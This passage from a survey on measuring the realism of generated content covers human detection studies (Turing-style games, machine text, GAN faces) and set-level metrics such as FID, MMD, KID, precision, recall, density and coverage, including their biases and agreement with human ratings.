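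Jones and Bergen accept that a significant difference from real people might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can be more convincing than most people, just as it can be a better poet than most. They add that the human witnesses might have caught up if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. This is a fair defence of the claim that the machine is good at convincing people, but it doesn't make the machine realistic as a sample of human conversation, because people judged against each other average 50%, however much they vary. GPT-5, a different model tested in longer games, came closer to that at 59%.

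In the simpler version of the test, the judge talks to one partner, who is either a person or a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats of this kind. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, and 60% when it was a bot. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Some people take this 70% as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* points out that it was a forecast, separate from the test's criterion. A machine that judges identify 69% of the time would meet the 70% mark, even though it is easy to tell from a person on average.

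In the three-party games, interrogators compared their partners with their own ideas of a person and a machine. Most made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. The interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions were the most accurate, but few did so, and they may have been more skilful anyway.

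The Finnish judges misjudged what the model could do. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial language as evidence that a respondent was human, but they were right in only two, because the model had usually written the colloquial answer. Segersven and Henttonen note that judging by language had been the most reliable strategy in earlier games between people, where it exposed outsiders who were pretending to belong to a group. The model's prompt also gave it an advantage by specifying an answer about as long as the human respondent's.

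### Generated items that seem more real than real ones

Generated faces can also be what psychologists call hyperrealistic, meaning that people judge them real more often than they do photographs of real faces. Gray and colleagues tested faces from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. Untrained people with ordinary face recognition identified 30% to 31% of the generated faces as not real, and performed below chance. "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, identified 41%. A general tendency to answer "real" could explain the missed fakes, but not the below-chance performance, which requires people to judge the generated faces real more often than the photographs.

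The usual explanation, which Gray and colleagues take from earlier research, is that GAN faces are too average. Most real faces lie near the middle of the range on any one feature, and training reinforces these common features at the expense of rare ones. The resulting faces seem familiar and unremarkable, and people take that as a sign that they are real. If this is right, hyperrealism comes from a lack of diversity, and a generator that produced unusual faces as often as they occur in real life would fool people less often.

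The effect doesn't extend to all generators. Ivory and colleagues found the opposite with Firefly, a diffusion model, whose faces passed as real far less often than photographs did. Participants also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd, so these faces weren't too average. The two experiments differed in more than the generator, since participants in the Firefly test saw labelled examples first. In Ivory and colleagues' test of cloned voices, which copy a particular speaker, participants were 54% accurate and still called the real voices real more often than the clones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also reports no hyperrealism.

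In a small example from text, one annotator for Wang and colleagues judged 85% of GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine Arabic to be human, but only 69% of the real ones. In the Gulf dialect, the same model's tweets passed as human less often than real ones, 73% against 81%. The overall accuracy for Arabic tweets, 50.1%, does not show this difference between dialects.

A high rate of "human" answers to generated media is not enough to establish hyperrealism. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), people in every country rated generated media as more likely to come from a person than from a machine. People who trust most of what they see would give similar ratings, but they would rate real media as at least as likely to be human-made.

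### Why studies of text disagree

Studies disagree on whether people can recognise machine-written text. Loth and colleagues report that they cannot, while Wang and colleagues report that they almost always can. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements on ten genres of text, and their results fall between the two.

| Study | Judges | Texts | Task | Result |
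|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 people, mostly university-educated Europeans | News fragments, about 98% from language models | Rate each from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" | No significant difference between human and machine text |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | 500 texts, half from language models | Label each text | About 59% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 native speakers who study language models or work with them | 16 datasets in 9 languages | Mostly, pick the human text from a pair | 87.6% correct on average |

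Loth and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. They deliberately included few human texts because they mainly wanted to compare language models with each other. If 2% of the 2,318 judgements concerned human texts, the comparison between human and machine uses only about 46 judgements, too few to detect anything but a fairly large difference. The reported numbers are also not quite consistent. Each participant supposedly judged at least 5 fragments, and half judged 12 or more, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each.

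The average ratings for the six models were also close to the middle of the scale, but this doesn't necessarily mean that everyone was unsure. Loth and colleagues identified one group of participants who distrusted nearly everything and another who trusted nearly everything, and their ratings partly cancel out. The data support the more limited conclusion that the news fragments didn't strike most readers as machine-written.

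Kalashnikova and colleagues used equal numbers of human and machine texts and kept 7,943 judgements after quality checks, so 59% accuracy is clearly better than guessing. By the formula for single items, it implies a total variation distance of at least 0.18. Two automatic detection tools reached 88% on the same texts, which implies a distance of at least 0.76, so most people missed most of the detectable difference. Practice hardly helped, with a learning effect of 0.1% to 0.2%.

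Wang and colleagues recruited experts to find the upper limit of human ability. Six of their 19 annotators were students with one or two years of research experience in detecting machine text. In Loth and colleagues' study, participants who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Merely using chatbots seems to help less. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their chatbot use or knowledge of language models. But the five frequent users who almost never erred in Russell and colleagues' study used the models for writing, which probably taught them what the models' prose is like.

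Wang's annotators also had an easier task. Most of them compared a human text with a machine text, while the participants in the other two studies judged each text on its own. The annotators could use formatting as a clue too, because the machine texts often had bullet points and bold type while the human texts were usually plain blocks. Wang and colleagues think this may result from how people collected and converted the human texts. Such clues raise accuracy without showing that the sentences themselves differ.

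Length and domain account for much of the variation within the study. The annotators scored between 80% and 100% on news, but only 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on short Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to the large amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data. However, Kalashnikova and colleagues found factual and structured formats easier to identify than complex genres, so a ranking of domains from one study may not hold in another.

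Knowing a subject can make people worse at spotting fakes about it. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South African participants were better than others at recognising true news about their country but worse at spotting generated fake news about it. Both results came from their greater trust in the stories, which made them more inclined to answer "true".

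The instructions given to the model also affect how well people detect its text. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to write new prompts that called for specific details, less formulaic structure and more varied length and tone. On 13 datasets, the same annotators averaged 72.5% accuracy, compared with 87.6% in the original test. They still recognised some texts by a uniform structure, irrelevant hashtags or an oddly optimistic tone, and the texts still lacked cultural nuances.

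Annotators in the same study also said which texts they liked best. They mostly preferred the human text when they could identify it. For the summaries and tweets, where they often couldn't, they preferred a machine text in at least two thirds of cases. For emotional questions, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human answers, taken from a public forum, were mean-spirited. Readers' preferences may therefore change once they guess who wrote the text.

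### Human judgement as a standard

People can fail to tell real content from generated content because the two don't differ, or because they miss the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Over 3,800 people read short stories that involved deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. The researchers asked some participants to pick the human answer and others to pick the AI answer. They then trained a simple statistical model to tell the answers apart using about a dozen features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

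| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to find the AI answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People asked to find the human answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Statistical model (accuracy) | 98.3% | 92.5% |

Even once people could hardly find the human answer, a few simple features still identified it more than nine times out of ten. GPT-5 itself, acting as judge, reached a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. People did notably better when asked to find the machine's answer than when asked to find the human's, although the pairs were of the same kind, so the wording of the question also affects the score.

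A human test is the right standard when the goal is to learn how people will react, for example when a company wants to know whether customers will notice that a photograph is generated. It is also the right standard for a metric meant to predict those reactions. The participants should resemble the eventual audience and see the items under similar conditions. Ivory and colleagues found that skill at judging faces explained only 2% of the variation in skill at judging voices, so people who judge one kind of material well aren't necessarily good judges of another. For specialised material the audience may be experts, such as chemists who judge whether a molecule could exist.

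Human judgement is a poor standard for deciding whether generated data can replace real data, because differences that no reader would notice can affect a program trained on the data or statistics drawn from it. Pagan and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier for this reason. Raters, like Theis's ideal observer, also learn about a generator only from the items they have seen, and a few dozen items are not enough to show that it produces some uncommon kind too rarely.

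Using language models as judges instead of people doesn't reliably show whether something is real, because the results depend on the model and the medium. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the human conversation from a pair of transcripts 78% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, nine models averaged 45% accuracy, while human judges reached 73%. Several models tended to call most dialogues human.

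Human standards also shift over time. Judges who learn that models can write slang will stop treating it as proof that the writer is a person, and the same conversations may then fool fewer of them. Last year's score reflects what people expected then, so developers who want to know whether a new generator is more realistic than last year's need to show both generators' output to the same people in the same test.

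## Comparing a generated set with a real one

Developers usually use a computer to compare thousands of generated items with thousands of real ones, far more than a person could judge. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps that most metrics for this comparison share. The computer turns every item into an embedding, treats each set of embeddings as a sample from a distribution, and calculates how far apart the two distributions are.

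The embedding is necessary because comparing raw data directly works poorly. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values, although no viewer would notice. For images, researchers usually take the embedding from Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vegetables. The embedding consists of the 2,048 numbers that the network calculates just before it assigns a category.

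### The Fréchet distance

The most widely used metric for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, reduces each set of embeddings to its mean μ and its covariance Σ. The covariance records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and which of them rise and fall together. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is 0 when the means and covariances are equal, and it has no upper limit. Researchers use the same formula with other networks for video, sound and protein structures.

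Lee and Kim (2026) explain in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that the Fréchet distance compares two bell curves, or Gaussian distributions, fitted to the embeddings of the two sets. It is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one bell curve must move to form the other. If the real embeddings don't form a bell curve, the formula still gives a number, but that number depends only on the means and covariances.

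When each item is a single number, the formula becomes (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose the real items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A generated set with mean 0.5 and the same variance scores 0.5² = 0.25. A set with mean 0 but a standard deviation of 0.5 also scores 0.25, so the score doesn't distinguish a shifted set from one that lacks variety. A set made up of equal numbers of −1s and +1s scores 0 because its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, although it looks nothing like a bell curve.

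The problem remains with more dimensions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows two visibly different pentagons of points in the plane whose Fréchet distance is 0.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the items directly, without first reducing each set to a bell curve. A function called a kernel, written k(x, y), gives the similarity of two items, and

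MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. Otherwise, items are on average more similar to others in their own set than to items in the other set, and the result is positive.

A common kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is the kernel's width. It is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when σ is larger. The table gives the scores of the three generated sets above, assuming the sets are so large that chance has no effect.

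| Generated set | Fréchet distance | MMD², width 1 | MMD², width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| Bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| Only −1 and +1 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.00007 |

With a width of 1, MMD detects the set of −1s and +1s, which the Fréchet distance misses. With a width of 3, all the values count as similar, and the score for that set falls almost to zero. *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways to choose the width. One uses the median distance between items, and the other tries several widths and keeps the one that gives the largest MMD. *M3-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating generated radiology images, averages over several widths instead.

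An MMD of 0.02 has no fixed meaning because the value depends on the kernel and the scale of the embeddings. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) points out that MMD can rank generators under one fixed setting but does not show whether any of them is good.

The best-known version for images, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), has no width to choose. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) defines it with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³ on Inception embeddings, where d is now the number of dimensions. KID doesn't assume bell curves, but it can still miss differences in shape. For single numbers, this kernel only compares the averages of x, x² and x³. Those averages are 0, 1 and 0 for both the bell curve and the set of −1s and +1s, so KID also gives that set a perfect score.

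MMD also becomes worse at detecting differences as the number of dimensions grows. Theis warns that finding defects in reasonably sized images or videos might therefore take a very large number of examples.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) calculate separate scores for fidelity and diversity. They draw a sphere around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour among the other real embeddings. Together, the spheres mark out the region where real items lie. They do the same for the generated set, then count how many items from each set fall inside the other set's region. They use k = 3 and 50,000 images from each set.

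Naeem and colleagues later proposed two replacements, density and coverage, which use only the spheres around real items.

| Metric | Measures | Spheres around | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fidelity | Real items | Share of generated items inside at least one sphere |
| Recall | Diversity | Generated items | Share of real items inside at least one sphere |
| Density | Fidelity | Real items | Average number of spheres that contain each generated item, divided by k |
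| Coverage | Diversity | Real items | Share of spheres that contain at least one generated item |

For the set of −1s and +1s, precision is almost certainly 1, because both values lie among the real ones. Recall is 0 because every generated value has exact duplicates. Its nearest neighbours are at distance zero, so its sphere has a radius of zero and contains no real values.

The replacements deal with outliers. An odd photograph in the real set lies far from its neighbours and so gets a huge sphere, and a generator can raise its precision by producing unrealistic images inside that sphere. In an example by Naeem and colleagues, precision was 100% for this reason, while density was 60%. Recall has a similar problem with odd generated items, whose huge spheres can contain real items that the generator never imitates.

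Density and coverage also have known values for a perfect generator. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1, and the expected coverage for large sets of equal size is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5. These values hold for any kind of data and any number of dimensions. Precision and recall have no such simple formula, so their best attainable values vary between datasets.

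### Do the fidelity and diversity scores work?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including these two, on artificial data for which they knew roughly what a sound metric should return. Every metric failed many of the checks. In one check, the two sets had no overlap in one dimension but identical distributions in many others, and the matching dimensions masked the large difference. In another, no metric reliably distinguished continuous numbers from rounded numbers of the same kind. Density rose to about 200 in some high-dimensional cases, although identical distributions scored about 1.

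Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They answer the objection that real data look nothing like their artificial sets by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful if its users know which failures matter for their data.

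Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to fix density and coverage in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. They show how a good density score can hide a bad item. For example, with k = 2, two generated items that each lie inside three real spheres count 3/2 each, and a third that lies inside none counts 0. The average is 1, the score of a perfect generator. Capping each item's contribution at 1 lowers the average to 2/3. They also shrink the largest spheres to the median size and calibrate both scores so that a set in which 30% of the items are bad should score 0.7.

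On CIFAR-10, the best generators scored only about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 40% good images and 60% bad ones. But the bad images in their calibration tests were pure noise, and a real generator's faults are subtler. They also note that the highest scores seem to rise with training set size, from 0.4 with 50,000 images to 1.0 with 14 million, so a low score may partly reflect the dataset.

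Vashist and colleagues object to the spheres because an item counts the same wherever it lies inside one. They added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs until the damage was obvious. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, and density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18. The choice of k also affects the scores. For one generator, raising k from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78.

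One proposal is to measure distances directly. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated item to its nearest real item, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real item to its nearest generated one. Lower scores are supposed to be better, and Chamfer-Fidelity did rise steadily in the noise test, from 31.4 to 35.0.

Their own figures suggest that this rule has a limit. Ten thousand real photographs scored a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59 against other real photographs. A generator called iMeanFlow scored 10.50 with the same kind of embedding and the same number of images. Its images were slightly nearer to real photographs than real photographs are to each other, perhaps because they were more average. Developers who use the metric need to know what real items score and to treat anything lower as a fault too.

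### Training a classifier

A classifier can also measure the distance between the two sets. The better it separates unseen real items from unseen generated ones, the further apart the sets are. The simplest version reports the classifier's accuracy, which gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, as a person's accuracy does.

Krimmel and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead, to estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If D(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to item x being real, then

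JS ≥ ½ × average of log₂ D(x) over real items + ½ × average of log₂(1 − D(x)) over generated items + 1

A classifier that always outputs 50% scores −½ − ½ + 1 = 0, and one that is always certain and always right scores 1. Apart from sampling error, no classifier can score above the true divergence, and the ideal classifier reaches it. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal classifier gives heads a 42% chance of coming from the fair coin and tails a 62.5% chance, and the divergence is 0.03. Overconfidence lowers the score. A classifier that output 10% for heads and 90% for tails would score −0.42, which is a valid lower bound but useless because the divergence is never negative.

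For the three sets in the MMD table, the true divergences are about 0.04, 0.13 and 1. The third is the maximum possible because a classifier can tell that set from the real one just by checking whether a value is exactly −1 or +1.

A powerful classifier can memorise its training items and so appear to separate two identical distributions. Krimmel and colleagues therefore split both sets in half, train the classifier on one half of each and calculate the score on the other. They also train it on several representations of the same items and, using only the training halves, choose the one that separates the sets best. They can compare representations because the score always runs from 0 to 1.

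A low score may only mean that the classifier was weak or had too few examples. A very good classifier gives almost every generator a score near 1, so its scores hardly rank them. Veyret and colleagues' classifier, for example, was almost perfect on chats from several generators, even though volunteers ranked those generators far apart.

### What the embedding leaves out

Lee and Kim describe an experiment in which researchers damaged real videos by applying either one distortion to all the frames of a clip or a new distortion of similar strength to each frame, which made the clip flicker. The usual Fréchet distance for video, which uses an embedding from a network trained to recognise actions, barely penalised the flicker. The same formula was more sensitive to it with an embedding from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on unlabelled video.

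The usual remedy is therefore to change the embedding, but the new one has to suit the data. For handwritten digits and spectrograms of sound recordings, which look very different from the photographs Inception-v3 was trained on, Naeem and colleagues got more sensible results from a network with random weights.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that FID scores can differ vastly because of details in image preparation, such as the slightly different ways common software libraries shrink images before the network processes them. A standard program, cleanfid, holds these choices constant so that scores from different laboratories are comparable.

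Developers can also train a generator to lower its Fréchet distance directly. *AdvFD* (2026) describes "Fréchet hacking", in which the score improves quickly for the embedding used in training and much more slowly for others. Vashist and colleagues report that after such training with Inception embeddings, a generator that had needed 99 steps per image worked in one step, and its FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39. Its Fréchet distance with DINOv2, an embedding it had not trained on, rose from 80 to 124. Reducing the number of steps may account for some of the loss in quality, but FID did not detect any, so a generator trained on one embedding needs to be tested on another.

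### Too few samples

FID tends to be too high when calculated from a limited number of images. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the expected score from N generated images is approximately the true score plus K/N, where K is a constant that depends on the generator.

This error is easy to see with real photographs, because their true score should be 0. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs with the full set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Multiplying each score by its number of photographs gives between 41,000 and 42,500, so nearly all of the score comes from the sample size.

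Using the same number of images for every generator does not solve the problem, because K differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with identical designs, and the number of images determined which had the lower FID. To correct for this, they calculate the FID for 15 different numbers of images, plot the results against 1/N, fit a straight line and extend it to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images. For the real photographs, a line through the scores for 10,000 and 50,000 images gives about 0.03 at 1/N = 0, close to the correct value.

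Another remedy is to use KID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* shows that KID has an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average for any number of images, and that no such estimator exists for FID. When the true value was 0, KID estimates from 2,000 images were essentially always 0, while FID estimates were still quite large. But Chong and Forsyth note that KID has a relatively high variance, so any one estimate may still be off.

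Räisä and colleagues found that the number of real items also affected all of the fidelity and diversity scores, in many cases even at around 10,000 items. They recommend checking whether a different number would change the ranking.

### Fidelity and diversity in one number

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of a face generator, StyleGAN. One version produced good faces with limited variety, and another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. These two versions had almost equal FID scores, but the second had much lower precision and higher recall. Precision and recall together therefore show which version suits a given purpose.

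FID can get worse as individual images get better. When Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, takes more steps to remove noise, its pictures score higher on ImageReward, an automatic rating of single images, but their FID against COCO, a set of everyday photographs, rises. Lee and Kim explain this by splitting the Fréchet distance into contributions from different directions in the embedding space. Two thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The generated pictures were becoming less like the cluttered photographs in COCO, so FID correctly measured the difference between the sets but was misleading about image quality.

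*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) points out that precision and recall, as originally defined, depend only on which items are possible, not on how often they occur. If half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, a generator that produces 99% cats could get perfect scores on both. In practice, the spheres make the scores somewhat sensitive to such imbalances. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) proposes calculating a density ratio at every point instead. The ratio is near 0 where generated items have no real counterparts and near 2 where real items have no generated ones, so a developer can see where the generator fails.

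### Copies of the training data

A program that stored 50,000 training photographs and returned them unchanged would get an FID of 0.85, which would normally count as very strong. Vashist and colleagues measured that score for real photographs. The program's output is a sample of real data, so it has to score well on any distance between sets. Chamfer-Fidelity gives the best possible score, 0, to items copied from the reference set. But copying matters a great deal when the training data are medical scans or the developer claims that the generator creates new pictures.

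Researchers usually check for copying separately. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) compares each generated face with the eight most similar training images and concludes from the visible differences that its generator isn't copying. Looking at examples like this can reveal widespread copying but can't rule out occasional copies. *M3-Score* gives memorisation its own score, alongside fidelity and coverage, and Salvy and colleagues name several other metrics for it.

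A similarity score alone is hard to interpret, since two independent photographs of the same building can be almost identical. Real items that the developer kept out of training provide a baseline. If generated items are much closer to the training set than these held-out items are, the generator is probably copying.

### Scores for single items

A distance between sets does not show which items caused it, and a generator with an excellent score can still produce an absurd picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore define a realism score for a single generated item. For each real item, they divide the radius of its sphere by the distance between the real item and the generated one, and the score is the largest of these ratios. A score of 1 or more means the generated item lies inside at least one sphere.

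One oversized sphere could ruin such a score, so the larger half of the spheres is discarded first. In a test on 1,000 images for each of several categories from BigGAN, another image generator, the highest-scoring images generally showed a clear object, while the object in the lowest-scoring ones was often distorted beyond recognition. The distances in Chamfer-Fidelity work similarly, since each belongs to a particular image.

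Both methods treat an item as realistic if it is close to known real items, so they may classify an unusual but real photograph as unrealistic. Discarding the larger spheres makes this error more likely, because those surround rare items. When Vashist and colleagues looked at the generated images farthest from any real photograph, they found cluttered compositions, which are common in real life.

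## How well image metrics agree with human ratings

A distance between two sets of images is a useful measure of realism only if it agrees with people's judgments. To test this, researchers ask people to rate images from several generators, calculate the metric for the same generators and compare the two rankings.

### Checking a metric against people

The table shows a small example with invented figures. People compared pairs of images and chose the more realistic one. Each generator's win rate is the share of its comparisons it won, counting a tie as half a win.

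| Generator | Win rate | Rank by people | FID | Rank by FID | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 57% | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 51% | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 44% | 4 | 6.3 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 36% | 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 1 |

The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)) for n generators. In this example it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Many papers correlate win rates or ratings with the distance itself. Because a lower distance is better, this example would then give −0.8, and perfect agreement would be −1.

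Five generators can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 8 of these would give a correlation of 0.8 or more with the human ranking. A metric that ranked the generators at random would do this well about one time in 15. Collecting more votes makes the human ranking more certain, but it doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't add generators. Researchers often resample the votes to get a confidence interval, but that interval doesn't show how well the metric would do on other generators.

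A metric can also match human ratings of whole generators but not of single images. Suppose a metric detects only a faint grid pattern, and worse generators leave a stronger one. It would rank the generators perfectly but couldn't separate good images from bad ones by the same generator. Conversely, a metric that predicts the ratings of single images well would overrate a generator that keeps producing the same good image. FID scores only sets of images, so researchers can't test it against ratings of single images.

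### The Fréchet Inception Distance against people

In an influential early test, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements of images from many generators and compared them with 17 metrics. People found the images from the best diffusion models highly realistic, but FID and other common metrics did not reflect this. The researchers then tried other networks as the source of the embeddings and recommended DINOv2, which learns from images without category labels.

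*TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared FID and several newer metrics with two sets of human judgements. The first set came from the RAISE dataset, whose raters had judged how real each picture looked regardless of what it showed. Xu and colleagues sorted the dataset's 480 generated images by average rating, divided them into 24 groups of 20 and calculated each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs.

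For the second comparison, 24 participants each saw 200 pairs of images of the same kind of object and chose the image in each pair with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur or fabric. The images came from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. To check agreement between participants, the researchers repeatedly split them into halves and correlated the halves' rankings. The median correlation was 0.92, so the human ranking was stable.

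The table shows the correlation between each metric and the human judgements, where −1 is perfect agreement. The second comparison covers nine sources because it excludes one set of real photographs.

| Metric | Source of the embedding | RAISE, 24 groups | Texture study, 9 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| KID | Inception-v3 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CMMD | CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | +0.04 | −0.68 |
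| Gram-MMD | Texture statistics from DINOv2 | −0.69 | −0.60 |
| Gram-MMD | Texture statistics from an image compressor | −0.74 | −0.28 |
| TRIG | A network trained on textures | −0.75 | −0.75 |

FID got worse as people rated the images more realistic, though in either comparison a random ranking would give a correlation at least as far from zero about one time in five. The data show that FID failed to follow the ratings, but they don't establish that it runs in the opposite direction. For the texture study, Xu and colleagues report an interval of +0.30 to +0.52, but they calculated it by resampling votes, so it doesn't reflect the small number of sources.

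The sets were also far smaller than the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for FID. Twenty images are far too few to estimate how 2,048 numbers vary together. In the texture study, each source had fewer than 1,000 images. At that size, sampling error alone probably adds around 40 points to FID, judging by the figures that Vashist and colleagues report for real photographs. The eight generators' FIDs at 50,000 images all lie between 2 and 7.

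Sample size is probably not the whole explanation. KID uses the same Inception embedding as FID and doesn't have FID's bias in small samples, but it didn't agree with the ratings either. When Xu and colleagues applied the Fréchet formula to their own texture embedding, the correlations with the ratings were −0.59 and −0.60. This suggests that the embedding matters more than the formula. They did not test the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings, so their results don't show how well it works with them.

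FID did follow perceived realism in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a photograph of a laboratory plate on which viruses had left small holes in a layer of cells, and reproduced it in 3D software at three levels of realism. They cut each image into six patches and calculated the FID between each version's patches and those of the photograph. It was 122.80 for the most realistic version, 148.53 for the middle one and 166.65 for the least realistic.

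This is only weak evidence for FID. The researchers assigned the three levels themselves and did not report ratings from independent viewers. A metric that ordered three images at random would get the order right one time in six. Six patches are also too few for a reliable FID, although the order stayed the same when the researchers compared whole datasets of 100 and 1,000 rendered images with real ones.

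### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things. Raters of the RAISE images ignored what a picture showed, and participants in the texture study looked at surfaces. The Inception network was trained to recognise what a picture shows, which teaches a network to disregard small changes in texture. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this effect by blurring 50,000 images from each source. Under heavy blur, the real photographs got worse FID and KID scores than the generated images.

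The RAISE groups also varied much more in content than the three rendered plates. They contained all sorts of scenes, so a group could have a high FID against the COCO photographs simply because it showed different things. The plates had the same content as the photograph, so FID mainly measured differences in appearance. FID may therefore work better for comparing versions of the same scene than for comparing unrelated pictures.

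Agreement also depends on how much the images differ in quality. Radoynova and colleagues deliberately made the three versions look different. In the texture study, people easily separated real photographs from generated images, but the generators were close in quality. Participants comparing DiT with StyleGAN-XL chose DiT 42 times and StyleGAN-XL 16 times, and called 44 comparisons a tie. Even a fairly good metric will often rank such similar generators in the wrong order.

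TRIG's advantage comes partly from the choice of question, since its developers built it to measure texture and then asked participants about texture. Its equally strong result on RAISE, where raters judged realness in general, is therefore better evidence. CMMD did well only in the texture study. Several participants said that when both images looked obviously fake, they judged whether the content made sense instead, which may have helped CMMD because it is based on captions.

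A metric's agreement with viewers also doesn't show whether generated images can replace real ones for training. Radoynova and colleagues trained a program on each set of 100 rendered images and tested it on real photographs. Its average precision at finding the plate's wells was 0.92 after training on the most realistic set, 0.29 on the middle set and 0.44 on the least realistic set. By FID, the middle set was closer to the real photographs than the least realistic set.

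### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can replace human raters when there are too many images for people to look at. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. Each model compared a clear-day photograph taken from a car with a version that had added rain, snow, fog or darkness, and accepted the altered image if the change looked realistic and the rest of the scene was the same.

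Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on accepting 410 of 1,025 altered images and rejecting 187. They disagreed on the other 428 (42%). Gemini accepted 44% of the altered images, GPT-4o 72% and Claude 76%. Gemini also accepted 99% of real bad-weather photographs, more than the other two, so it was not simply stricter. It may have detected flaws in the altered images that they missed.

Here too, the models agreed much more on the ranking of the editing programs than on single images. The four best programs came in the same order whether the researchers used Gemini alone, the other two models or all three. The researchers recommend using the acceptance rates only for ranking.

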